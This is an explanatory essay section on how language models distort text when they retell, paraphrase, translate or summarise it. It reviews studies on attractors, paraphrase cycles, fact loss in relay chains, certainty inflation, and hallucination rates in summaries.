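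Suppose a story has a familiar version and a strange one, and every reteller has a prior of 0.8 for the familiar version. Each teller's message has a 10 percent chance of pointing to the version the teller doesn't hold. The chain starts from the strange version.

If a message points to the strange version, the reteller gives that version a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the familiar one a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The familiar version therefore has a posterior probability of 0.08/0.26, or 30.8 percent. If the message points to the familiar version, the same calculation gives 0.72/0.74, or 97.3 percent. The first reteller gets a message pointing to the strange version nine times out of ten, so its probability of ending up with the familiar version is 0.9 × 30.8 + 0.1 × 97.3, or about 37 percent. Repeating the calculation gives the following table.

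| Number of retellings | Probability of the familiar version, starting from the strange one | The same, starting from the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

At 80 percent, the switches in each direction cancel out. At each step, between seven and eight of every 100 chains switch from the familiar version to the strange one, and just as many switch back. The proportion of chains that hold each version settles, but individual chains keep changing. The theorem therefore does not predict that a particular story will stop changing, although people often assume that it does.

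More accurate messages slow the process without changing where it ends. Only perfect messages would preserve the strange version indefinitely. If messages are right 99 percent of the time, the chain needs ten retellings to reach the 37 percent it previously reached in one.

The result also depends on retellers choosing at random in proportion to the posterior. Suppose they always adopt the more probable version instead. If messages are right 90 percent of the time, retellers believe every message, because even after a message reporting the strange version, that version has a weight of 0.18 against 0.08 for the familiar one. The prior has no effect, and the chain drifts to 50 percent. If messages are right only 70 percent of the time, retellers adopt the familiar version whatever the message, and the strange version is gone after one step. The same prior of 80 percent can thus lead to a final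 share of 50, 80 or 100 percent for the familiar version, depending on how retellers decide and how noisy the messages are.

### Can a chain reveal what a model expects?

If a chain ends at the prior, running a chain should reveal the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They gave the model a man's age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan to use in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds and used the final answers to estimate the model's prior. They did the same for film takings, the length of poems, baking times, coin flips and judgments about causes.

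The results broadly resembled those from people, but for coin flips and causes, Zhu and Griffiths had to compare graphs by eye because the human data were available only as figures. They also tested whether the priors they found for causes helped predict other judgments by GPT-4. Using these priors instead of one that treats all values as equally likely raised the correlation between predictions and judgments from 0.72 to 0.79 for causes that prevent an effect, but only from 0.85 to 0.86 for causes that produce one.

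Cui and Yu (2025) questioned the coin results in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* In that task, the model is told how many of ten flips came up heads and predicts the number for 100 flips. A program then simulates ten new flips, using the predicted proportion as the chance of heads. GPT-4's chains ended mostly at all heads or all tails, which would mean that the model's starting assumption is that coins are completely biased.

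Cui and Yu pointed out that the procedure alone would produce the same extremes, even if the model had no such expectation. Suppose the model only scales up the number it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The simulated flips vary by chance, and sooner or later all ten come up the same. From then on, the model predicts either 0 every time or 100 every time.

Varying the starting point can distinguish the two explanations. If a model samples from a prior, its chains end at the same distribution wherever they start. If it only scales up the number, 30 percent of chains that start with three heads end at all heads, as do 70 percent of those that start with seven. Cui and Yu found that the starting point did affect where GPT-4o-mini's chains ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models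 it centred on a fair coin. In the lifespan task, the starting point did not affect where any model's chains ended. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so they did not show that their alternative explanation of its coin results is correct.

Both studies used single numbers, and a program added random variation between rounds. In a retelling chain, no program does this, and each model reads exactly what the previous one wrote. So even if a chain of lifespans ends at a model's prior, it is an open question whether a chain of stories does too.

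Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the same theory to models that learn from one another's output in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes their finding as subtle biases in the priors gradually growing stronger. In the worked example, the familiar version's share also rises at each step, from 37 to 57 to 68 percent, but never exceeds 80 percent. A bias can grow beyond the prior only if retellers choose the most probable version more often than sampling would, as in the example where the strange version disappeared at once.

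In their experiments, the models learned from examples in the prompt. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the comparison to fine-tuning, in which each generation of a model adjusts its internal numbers using a set of 50,000 passages. Fine-tuning is further from retelling, because a model doesn't change its internal numbers when it summarizes a report. But the study also suggests that a model's "prior" might include a preference for frequent wording and simple patterns, so it need not resemble a belief about the world.

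### Measuring the pull on a text

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* avoids the question of priors altogether. The researchers score a text for some property, such as how positive it sounds, let a chain of models rewrite it 50 times and score the result. They then fit a straight line to the scores from many chains:

final score = I + s × initial score

Here, I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 0, every text ends at the same score, whatever its initial score. If s is 1 and I is 0, every text keeps its score. For values of s in between, the line leaves one score unchanged. Setting the final score equal to the initial one gives I/(1 − s), which is the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

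Suppose that positivity runs from −1 to 1, the intercept I is 0.3 and the slope s is 0.4. The attractor then lies at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and its strength is 0.6, which means that each chain removes 60 percent of the text's remaining distance from the attractor. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends its first chain at 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.02. A second chain of the same length would take it to about 0.29, and a third to about 0.42. A very cheerful text that starts at 0.9 would fall to 0.66 after one chain and to about 0.56 after two.

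The study used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and two Mistral models. Each model had three tasks: to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. The 20 starting texts came from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. With five runs for each combination of model, task and starting text, this made 1,800 chains of 50 steps. Automatic tools scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length, and the starting texts were chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

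The attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued one, a difference of probably 0.22 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity had a stronger attractor than length, by 0.24 to 0.47, and toxic texts quickly became almost entirely harmless. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Giving the model more freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length.

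One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It begins "You are certainly no friend of mine" and ends in a string of insults. After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, the text was a eulogy for a dear friend. After 50 rounds of inspiration, it was a short essay on authentic relationships. The rephrased version stayed much closer to the original. It kept the accusation of lying, the refusal to apologize and the mention of Vietnam, but it now began "I need to end our friendship", although the original writer had denied that there was a friendship.

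Only the study's rephrasing results are directly relevant to retelling. The strongest attractors appeared in the continuation task, and a continuation isn't expected to convey the text before it. Still, the change from "no friend" to an ended friendship in the rephrasing task looks like Bartlett's replacement of the unfamiliar by the familiar, since it made the message a more ordinary kind of letter. One example can't establish a tendency, however.

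GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten their texts, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. People's retellings typically got shorter, but whether a model's do depends on the model and the prompt.

### How real are the measured attractors?

The fitted line showed an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any slope between 0 and 1 counts as an attractor, and measurement error tends to lower the slope.

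Scoring errors can produce an apparent attractor even if rephrasing never changes a text's real tone. The errors depend on the exact wording, so a rephrased text gets a somewhat different score from the original. The positivity tool in this study adds up ratings of individual words, so a synonym can easily change a text's score. Texts with unusually high initial scores got them partly by luck, and on average they will score lower the second time. If 80 percent of the variation in the initial scores is real and the rest is error, the slope of the new scores against the initial ones will be about 0.8 instead of 1. The formula will then give an attractor with a strength of 0.2, located at the average of the starting texts.

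The researchers checked their estimates by calculating each attractor from only the first 10 steps of the chains and comparing it with the texts after 50 steps. The scores had moved towards the predicted positions, and they appeared to cluster more tightly where the prediction was stronger. This suggests that measurement error isn't the whole explanation, because error alone would not make the scores cluster. But the researchers judged the match by looking at graphs and didn't measure it. The check is most convincing for toxicity, where the scores ended up in a narrow peak. It is less convincing for positivity under rephrasing, where the scores stayed about as spread out as they were at the start.

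Fitting a straight line can also identify only one attractor. In the chains of both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores gathered around two values. A single attractor estimated from such data may lie between them, where few texts end up.

The models settled in different places, which is the most useful result for the comparison with people. Llama 3 8B, for instance, had a lower attractor for positivity than four of the other five models. The researchers also compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. Where retellings of the same source settle therefore depends on how the model was trained, which is the sixth mark. The mark appears here only in a limited form, because these are general properties of a text and we can learn little from them about which motives or events a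 model would invent. Researchers could apply the same method to how certain a text sounds, or to the notes that an assistant keeps rewriting about its user.

### Wording that goes round in circles

When models repeatedly paraphrase single sentences, the wording often ends up alternating between two forms. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row, and each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means every version exactly repeats the one two steps before it, English sentences scored 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B also had an especially strong cycle.

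Wang and colleagues say this happens because paraphrasing can be undone. If "safeguard" is a good substitute for "protection", then "protection" is a good substitute for "safeguard", and a model with firm preferences will alternate between them. Translation and polishing produced similar cycles. The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models, so the preferred wordings seem to be partly shared. But the procedure encouraged repetition, because at each step the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one.

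Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested how much the outcome depends on the way the software picks each next word. When it always picked the most probable word, sentences soon repeated exactly or entered a short cycle. When it sometimes picked less probable words, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 rounds, though individual sentences in them often did. They also note that a single end state isn't guaranteed, since different starting sentences can end in different loops.

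In one of their examples, the starting sentence is "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5 7B alternates between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternates between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Llama's loop is just as stable, but the first step dropped the speaker, "we", and the later versions contained nothing from which to recover it. So a text that has stopped changing may no longer be faithful to the original.

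These cycles resemble the fifth mark, since people also tend to keep their own earlier version. The cycles don't require a schema, because a list of preferred synonyms would be enough to cause them. The instruction also matters. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that repeated paraphrasing may make texts converge in meaning, while repeated negation may make them diverge.

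### How a lorry became a bus

Some chains of retellings drift far from the original in no recognizable direction. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents from each of three collections, which covered book summaries, film scripts and news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of the statements in each version the original supported.

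One news item reports that a lorry driver has to pay a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai:

- After two rounds there is still a lorry driver, a fine and a damaged car, but the slabs have become a single slab.
- After ten rounds a bus receives a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell from it. The value of the car has become the amount of the fine.
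- After 50 rounds the rock hits the bus, which receives $50,000 in compensation, and there is an explosion.
- After 100 rounds the bus is a small car.

It is hard to name a schema that would produce this sequence. A bus that sheds rocks is stranger than a lorry that sheds slabs, so the tenth version is less ordinary than the source. Some later changes look like repairs. Once the story has a bus and a falling rock, it makes more sense for the rock to hit the bus, and for someone who is hit to receive compensation instead of a fine. Bartlett saw the same thing when retellers had to make sense of a damaged text. But the need to make sense of the text doesn't explain the explosion or the small car. The worst change for a reader who relies on the account is that the party at fault has become the victim.

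Accuracy depended heavily on which languages the text passed through. In the news texts, Llama lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B more than five times as fast. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the original supported only about 5 percent of the statements after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the languages differed because the models had seen less text in some of them. If so, much of this drift comes from the models' weaker skill in those languages, whereas Bartlett's readers distorted the story partly because of what they knew about how stories usually go.

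Ordinary rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily. A stricter prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more facts in the translation chains.

Mohamed and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. One article was about fines imposed on the English and Irish football associations after crowds booed the national anthems. At the lowest temperature, the booing was still in the text after 100 translations through French. At 0.75, the anthems themselves were "deemed offensive", and at 1, only "incidents" before the match remained.

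*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* found that a higher temperature made attractors stronger when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. This is compatible with the finding above because the measurements concern different things, and texts can all become bland while their wording differs. At a higher temperature, the output depends less on the source, so its wording varies more and it loses more facts. Its tone may then follow the model's own habits more closely, because less of the original remains to counteract them.

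### Stronger models and stricter instructions

The models in the translation chains had seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the results do not carry over to stronger models. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on short work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts such as a task's owner, a deadline and a budget. At each of six steps, a model saw only the previous message and had to restate the complete brief. Zeng then used twelve questions to check the final message separately.

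With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from 2026, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six steps in every format. With instructions to include every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, the model preserved all the facts. Making the model analyse the brief before passing it on changed the results by less than two percentage points. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model from 2024, between 61 and 82 percent survived.

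The format of the message mattered mainly for the small model. Zeng compared free prose, prose with an instruction to be precise, and three structured formats, including JSON with a fixed set of six labelled fields. After the small model first put the brief into JSON, only 80 percent of the facts were correct, compared with 96 percent for precise prose. Over the remaining steps, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with JSON, 14.5 with precise prose and almost 22 with free prose. After six steps, precise prose was still slightly more accurate than JSON, but the difference was within the margin of error.

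DeepSeek kept nearly all the names and numbers in its retellings, whereas these were among the first details to disappear from Bartlett's chains. This is strong evidence that models don't inevitably lose unfamiliar details early when they retell something. The comparison with people is unfair, though, because they had to work from memory, and the task differs from summarizing because nothing had to be left out. Zeng mentions another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, and attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content instead of restating it.

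The briefs also left little room for the distortions that interested Bartlett. Background knowledge doesn't make one invented person a likelier owner of a task than another, so a model's expectations could do little to distort the retelling. The twelve questions could detect a missing or altered fact, but not a motive or an explanation that a model had added.

Zeng also tested whether a chain would correct a mistake. After the third step, a program replaced the task owner's name with another plausible name, and the small model passed the message on three more times. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The replacement did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. No model could have restored the right name, since nothing else in the message indicated what it was. The true name survived about equally often in chains without the replacement,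 so a name's survival rate did not indicate whether it was correct.

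## What happens to hedges, sources and opposing views?

A chain of retellings can preserve a name or a budget but lose the words that show how far to trust it. Zeng's work briefs contained only flat statements, so they could not be used to test this. Ordinary prose also contains hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", which mark a claim as uncertain, and attributions, which identify whose claim it is. Certainty inflation occurs when a retelling drops the hedge and so states the claim more confidently than its source did. When a retelling drops the attribution, one person's opinion can look like fact.

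Two studies from 2026 measured how language models change the confidence expressed in a text, and their findings on the direction of the change seem to conflict. In one, a model moved both very confident and very tentative texts towards a moderate level of confidence. In the other, most models made sentences sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain.

### A news item after a hundred relays

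In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara built 100-step chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran each chain 100 times. At every step, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. In one last step, they instructed it to share the result with a human reader.

One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 of them, or 34 percent, survived all 100 steps, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words. Asking for a version for a human reader restored none of the lost details.

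The name of the city survived in every chain, and the mention of the city council survived in half of them. Dates and the result of the council's vote survived about a third of the time. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges disappeared much faster, with half of them lost within one to three steps.

The instruction explains part of the loss, since a model told to pick out the important parts must leave something out. When Zeng told a strong model to pass on everything, it lost almost nothing over six steps. But the instruction to pick out the important parts left the choice to the model, which kept the city and the money and dropped the objections and the polling figures.

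Ghafouri and Ferrara infer certainty inflation from the early loss of hedges, but counting hedges cannot establish it. The article contained only two hedges, and its three marked claims disappeared just as quickly. If a claim disappears along with its hedge, the reader never learns of the claim but isn't misled about how certain it was. Detecting inflation requires following individual claims to see whether they survive without their hedges.

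### Did the model only delete?

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, meaning that the model deleted information instead of replacing it. They conclude this because the texts got much shorter while staying close to the original in overall meaning. The relayed versions they later showed to readers don't fully support this conclusion.

In the original article, Councilman Robert Tran, who voted against the plan, argues that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to rise. He points to a parks project that went 40 percent over budget in 2019. The relayed version omits Tran and describes the library project itself as facing "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40 percent. It presents one opponent's opinion as fact and turns the parks project's overrun into a forecast for the libraries. It also gives the start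 date as January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the source and makes the two-year project last more than two and a half years.

Another source was a 37-word post by someone who was changing jobs and moving to Seattle, and whose last day at the old company was March 15. The relayed version, at 60 words, gave March 15 as the first day of the new job. It also added a search for housing, in which the writer insisted on being near the light rail line and in one of three named districts.

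These are single endpoints, and Ghafouri and Ferrara did not count additions across their chains. Additions could easily fail to show up in their averages, because a text can become shorter and stay on its topic while attributing one project's figure to another. Deletion was clearly the main change in the news chains, but it was not the only one.

### Ten texts drift towards the same level of confidence

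To test confidence directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called any link to weight "speculative", and the most emphatic called weight loss "a biological certainty". The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on an automatic measure of confidence that runs from 0 (none) to 10 (absolute certainty).

After 100 steps, all ten texts averaged around 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The cautious texts gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the emphatic ones lost between 1.29 and 2.60. Texts that started out assertive still ended slightly higher.

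After relaying, texts with similar scores could still make different claims. One emphatic source called it an irrefutable fact that sweeteners cause weight loss. The model replaced this claim about an effect with one about purpose, that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. That would be true even if sweeteners did not work.

One of the cautious sources suggested that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". In the relayed version, "compensatory eating habits later in the day" typically cancel out the calories saved. The model also credited this to "recent research", where the source had only "scattered observations". The eating habits are a good example of rationalization, because they turn a vague possibility into a mechanism that makes the uncertain result understandable.

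### Opposing views turn into a framework

Another source presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data, each as something people believe: that wide access brings benefits, that it creates risks, and that data practices affect public trust. It ended with the point that every approach has drawbacks.

After 100 steps, an average of only 0.91 of the three perspectives survived. A perspective counted as surviving if at least two of its keywords remained. The relayed texts tended to describe a structure, with pillars, dimensions or principles. A language model rated them from 1 (views that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. Only 59 percent of the final texts still acknowledged that every choice has drawbacks.

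The version shown to readers lists three trade-offs, such as "Utility vs. Security", but attributes no views to anyone. It turns a disagreement between people into a set of trade-offs for whoever manages the data to balance. However, the model's texts still argued only weakly for any position, averaging 1.88 on a five-point scale, up from 1.04.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested texts with four competing arguments, on housing and on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The arguments they had classed as strong kept 25 percent of their key phrases, and the weak ones kept 14 percent. Arguments for and against were preserved about equally well. When each argument was relayed on its own, the strong ones had little or no advantage. Competition seems to make weak arguments lose more, but with only eight arguments the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A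 key phrase can also remain after the reasoning behind it is lost. One relayed text about the speaker lists free expression, education, safety and reputation as the four pillars of a framework, but gives no reason for any of them.

Emotional posts became milder, and the two most intense lost more than three points on a seven-point scale. Anger, anxiety and joy usually remained recognizable, but after 100 steps only 4 percent of disgusted posts still read as disgusted, and 61 percent read as hopeful. Anxiety remained in 96 percent of cases at the end of the chain, but in only 27 percent once the model had to write for a human reader. In the human retellings that Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected, by contrast, people preserved how happy or sad a story was.

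### More credible, but less informative

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text to read either original or relayed versions. Those who read the original library article answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for the relayed version. Almost nobody in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or who had called the timeline unrealistic, because the relayed text mentioned neither. The difference in scores therefore reflects what the text had lost and has little to do with how well people read it.

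People rated the relayed versions of the sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an emphatic one. People also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. But the originals were oddly written. One described sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other described its results as "beyond question". Almost any sensible editor would have made them more believable, so the comparison is weak evidence about a normal, carefully hedged paragraph.

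The two effects also came from different readers. Knowledge fell among those who read the news article, and credibility rose among those who read the sweetener texts. Readers of the relayed news article noticed that something was missing and were less inclined to think they had enough information to form an opinion. Readers also rated the relayed discussion of the controversial speaker as much less fair to both sides (4.46, down from 6.46). So people can sometimes tell that a text has lost something, though they can't recover what it was.

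### One sentence, one rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied a much more common situation, in which a model rewrites one sentence once. They used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group selected for expressing uncertainty. Models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them for *The New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or put them into plain language.

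Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than the source. If c is the certainty a text expresses, the change for one sentence is

change = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and every sentence for which this isn't zero counts as distorted. Belem and colleagues did not calculate c for each text separately, because existing tools for doing so missed small differences. Instead, GPT-5.4 mini compared the two texts without knowing which was the original and chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It did this twice, with the order reversed. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as unchanged.

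To check GPT-5.4 mini's judgments, 129 people compared certainty in 240 of the pairs. The model's answers correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant, so it is at least as good a guide to the general impression as one person would be. But the participants agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

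The table gives the share of rewrites with changed certainty, in percent, followed by the number of increases for each decrease.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
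| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In one paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a statement that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in prescribing antibiotics into a statement that it heavily influences the decision. This is certainty inflation in the strict sense, because the paraphrase keeps the claim and removes only the hedge.

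Most of the shifts were small. If only clear differences count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Some of the small shifts may be errors by the judge. In an early trial with a simpler set of answers, it compared 100 pairs written to be equally certain and marked nine as increases and four as decreases. The high rates in the table are best read as counts of any detectable change, and most of these changes would not alter a reader's decision.

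Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7 percent of the news rewrites, less often than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. All five models changed certainty more often when they were made to always choose the most probable next word, mostly because they increased it more often. The most probable wording of a finding often seems to be a more confident one. In the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues, by contrast, less randomness had helped preserve facts.

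When models paraphrased their own output five times, the scientific findings changed mainly in the first step, but the X-ray sentences kept gaining certainty. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the source grew from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five, while the share that sounded less certain barely changed. In one chain of paraphrases, "there could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more hedges to drop.

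Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed the average bias, but someone relying on a single sentence still faces about a 40 percent chance that it has changed.

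### Do the two results fit together?

A pull towards a moderate level could produce both results. If a rewrite moved every text halfway towards 4.4 on the ten-point scale, a cautious text at 3 would rise to 3.7 and an emphatic one at 7 would fall to 5.7. Ghafouri and Ferrara deliberately included extreme texts of both kinds, so they saw movement in both directions. Scientists and radiologists rarely write that something is "beyond question". If most of their sentences are below the level that models tend to produce, most changes will be increases.

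Belem and colleagues' results partly support this. A scientific finding's original certainty clearly affected whether models made it sound more or less certain. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the findings in the least certain quarter and lowered it for 20 to 50 percent of those in the most certain quarter.

Other details fit less well with a pull toward moderate certainty. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20 percent of the findings that were already among the most certain, which such a pull should have lowered. It should also have made the X-ray sentences more tentative, since many of them state plainly that a lung is clear, but repeated paraphrasing produced almost no extra decreases in their certainty.

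Perhaps models tend to remove conspicuous signs of attitude rather than adjust the text towards a particular level of confidence. They would then cut "perhaps theoretically possible" for the same reason as "irrefutable fact", and keep "the right lung is clear" because it contains no such sign. But this can't be the whole explanation either, since some texts about sweeteners still contained hedges after models relayed them.

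No experiment has yet shown which of these explanations is right. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored texts on an absolute scale, using one model and making 100 requests for the important parts. Belem and colleagues compared pairs, using other models and mostly making one request for a full rewrite. Their ranking shows which findings were more certain than others, but not whether they would score above or below 4.4 on the ten-point scale. Scoring both sets of texts with both measures would be a simple test.

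How much a model hedges depends on the request as well as the source. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the claims and withdrew another 7.9 percent. It also added doubts with no basis in the paragraph to almost every paragraph that analysed results. When asked only to polish the same kind of text, it added almost none. A request to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, produced about 80 percent of the effect of the peer-review request.

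With the same sources, changing the instruction was enough to make a model far more cautious. Two doctoral students compared Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the withdrawn claims had been overstated, although most of the added doubts were redundant. Withdrawing an overstated claim may be welcome in a draft, but it makes an account of what the scientists claimed unfaithful.

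### Journalists also make findings sound more certain

People often overstated the certainty of findings long before language models existed. Belem and colleagues cite studies of press releases and science news in which people did this with around 30 percent of findings. They also used their own judge to compare news texts written by people with models' news rewrites of the same 397 findings. It detected a change of certainty, in either direction, in 23.9 percent of the human texts and 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the models' rewrites.

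This makes it harder to attribute the models' rates entirely to imitation of the average news story. It doesn't show that models are worse than journalists at the same job, because the journalists had other information and other aims, and weren't asked to compress one finding into one sentence. No one seems to have tested whether certainty would also build up along a chain of people told only to preserve the meaning.

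### Which of the six marks appear?

In the news chains, the retellings clearly get shorter, and the later versions change little. Deletion alone could produce both effects. The early losses do not follow Bartlett's pattern, since the model kept an unfamiliar place name but dropped percentages, quotations and who held the opinions. Most of what it dropped first was evidence for the story or doubts about it.

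The models also replaced unfamiliar material with familiar material, though in a different form from Bartlett's. In these chains, disagreements between people became lists of considerations, a familiar form of explanatory writing. The models also changed certainty by replacing words, not only by deleting them. In news rewrites that differed from the source by no more than one word in length, several models still raised certainty in about half of the cases by replacing a cautious verb with a stronger one. In retelling the sweetener text, a model added eating habits as a reason, but one example cannot show how common such additions are.

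Some evidence suggests that whether a retelling raises or lowers certainty also depends on the reteller. Given the same X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often. In Bartlett's account, such differences come from what retellers know and expect, so a model might strengthen claims it agrees with. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models how far they agreed with each scientific finding. Agreement was almost unrelated to whether the rewrite sounded more certain (correlation about −0.1). The models may instead have learned ways of writing, such as the confident tone of science news, and applied them regardless of a claim's content.

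## Do unfaithful summaries make the source more sensible than it was?

Most people who use a model's summary read one summary of one document, not the last in a long chain of retellings. That one summary can still be unfaithful, and researchers have counted such errors for years. The counts measure how often summaries depart from the source, but usually not whether the departures make the content more sensible, as Bartlett's account of retelling would predict.

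An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a document contains this passage:

> Marta locked the shop at six. On her way to the bus stop, she put her keys in a litter bin. The next morning, the owner found the door open and nothing missing.

Nothing in the passage explains the keys. A summary can deal with them in at least three ways.

| Summary | The unexplained event |
|---|---|
| Marta locked up at six, then put her keys in a litter bin. In the morning the door was open, but nothing was missing. | Kept, and still unexplained |
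| Marta locked up at six. In the morning the door was open, but nothing was missing. | Left out |
| Marta locked up at six, then accidentally threw her keys away with some rubbish. In the morning the door was open, but nothing was missing. | Explained |

Only the summary with the accident is a rationalization in Bartlett's sense, because it adds material that makes Marta's behaviour understandable. The summary that leaves out the keys also reads more smoothly than the source, and an investigator relying on it would miss the most important detail. But everything in it is true to the passage, so a program that checks for unsupported statements would not flag it. The same program might count the accident as one error, just as it would if the summary said Marta locked up at seven.

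### How often do summaries go wrong?

Researchers generally distinguish content that contradicts the source, content that the source does not support, and omissions. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) similarly separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, produced by four systems that are now obsolete. Between 73 and 79 percent of the summaries contained a hallucination. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor of London, but the article was about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate.

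The journalists' own summaries, which were the opening sentences of the articles, did no better by this measure, at 76.9 percent. They often contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The systems were trained on such sentences, which probably made them more likely to add details. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

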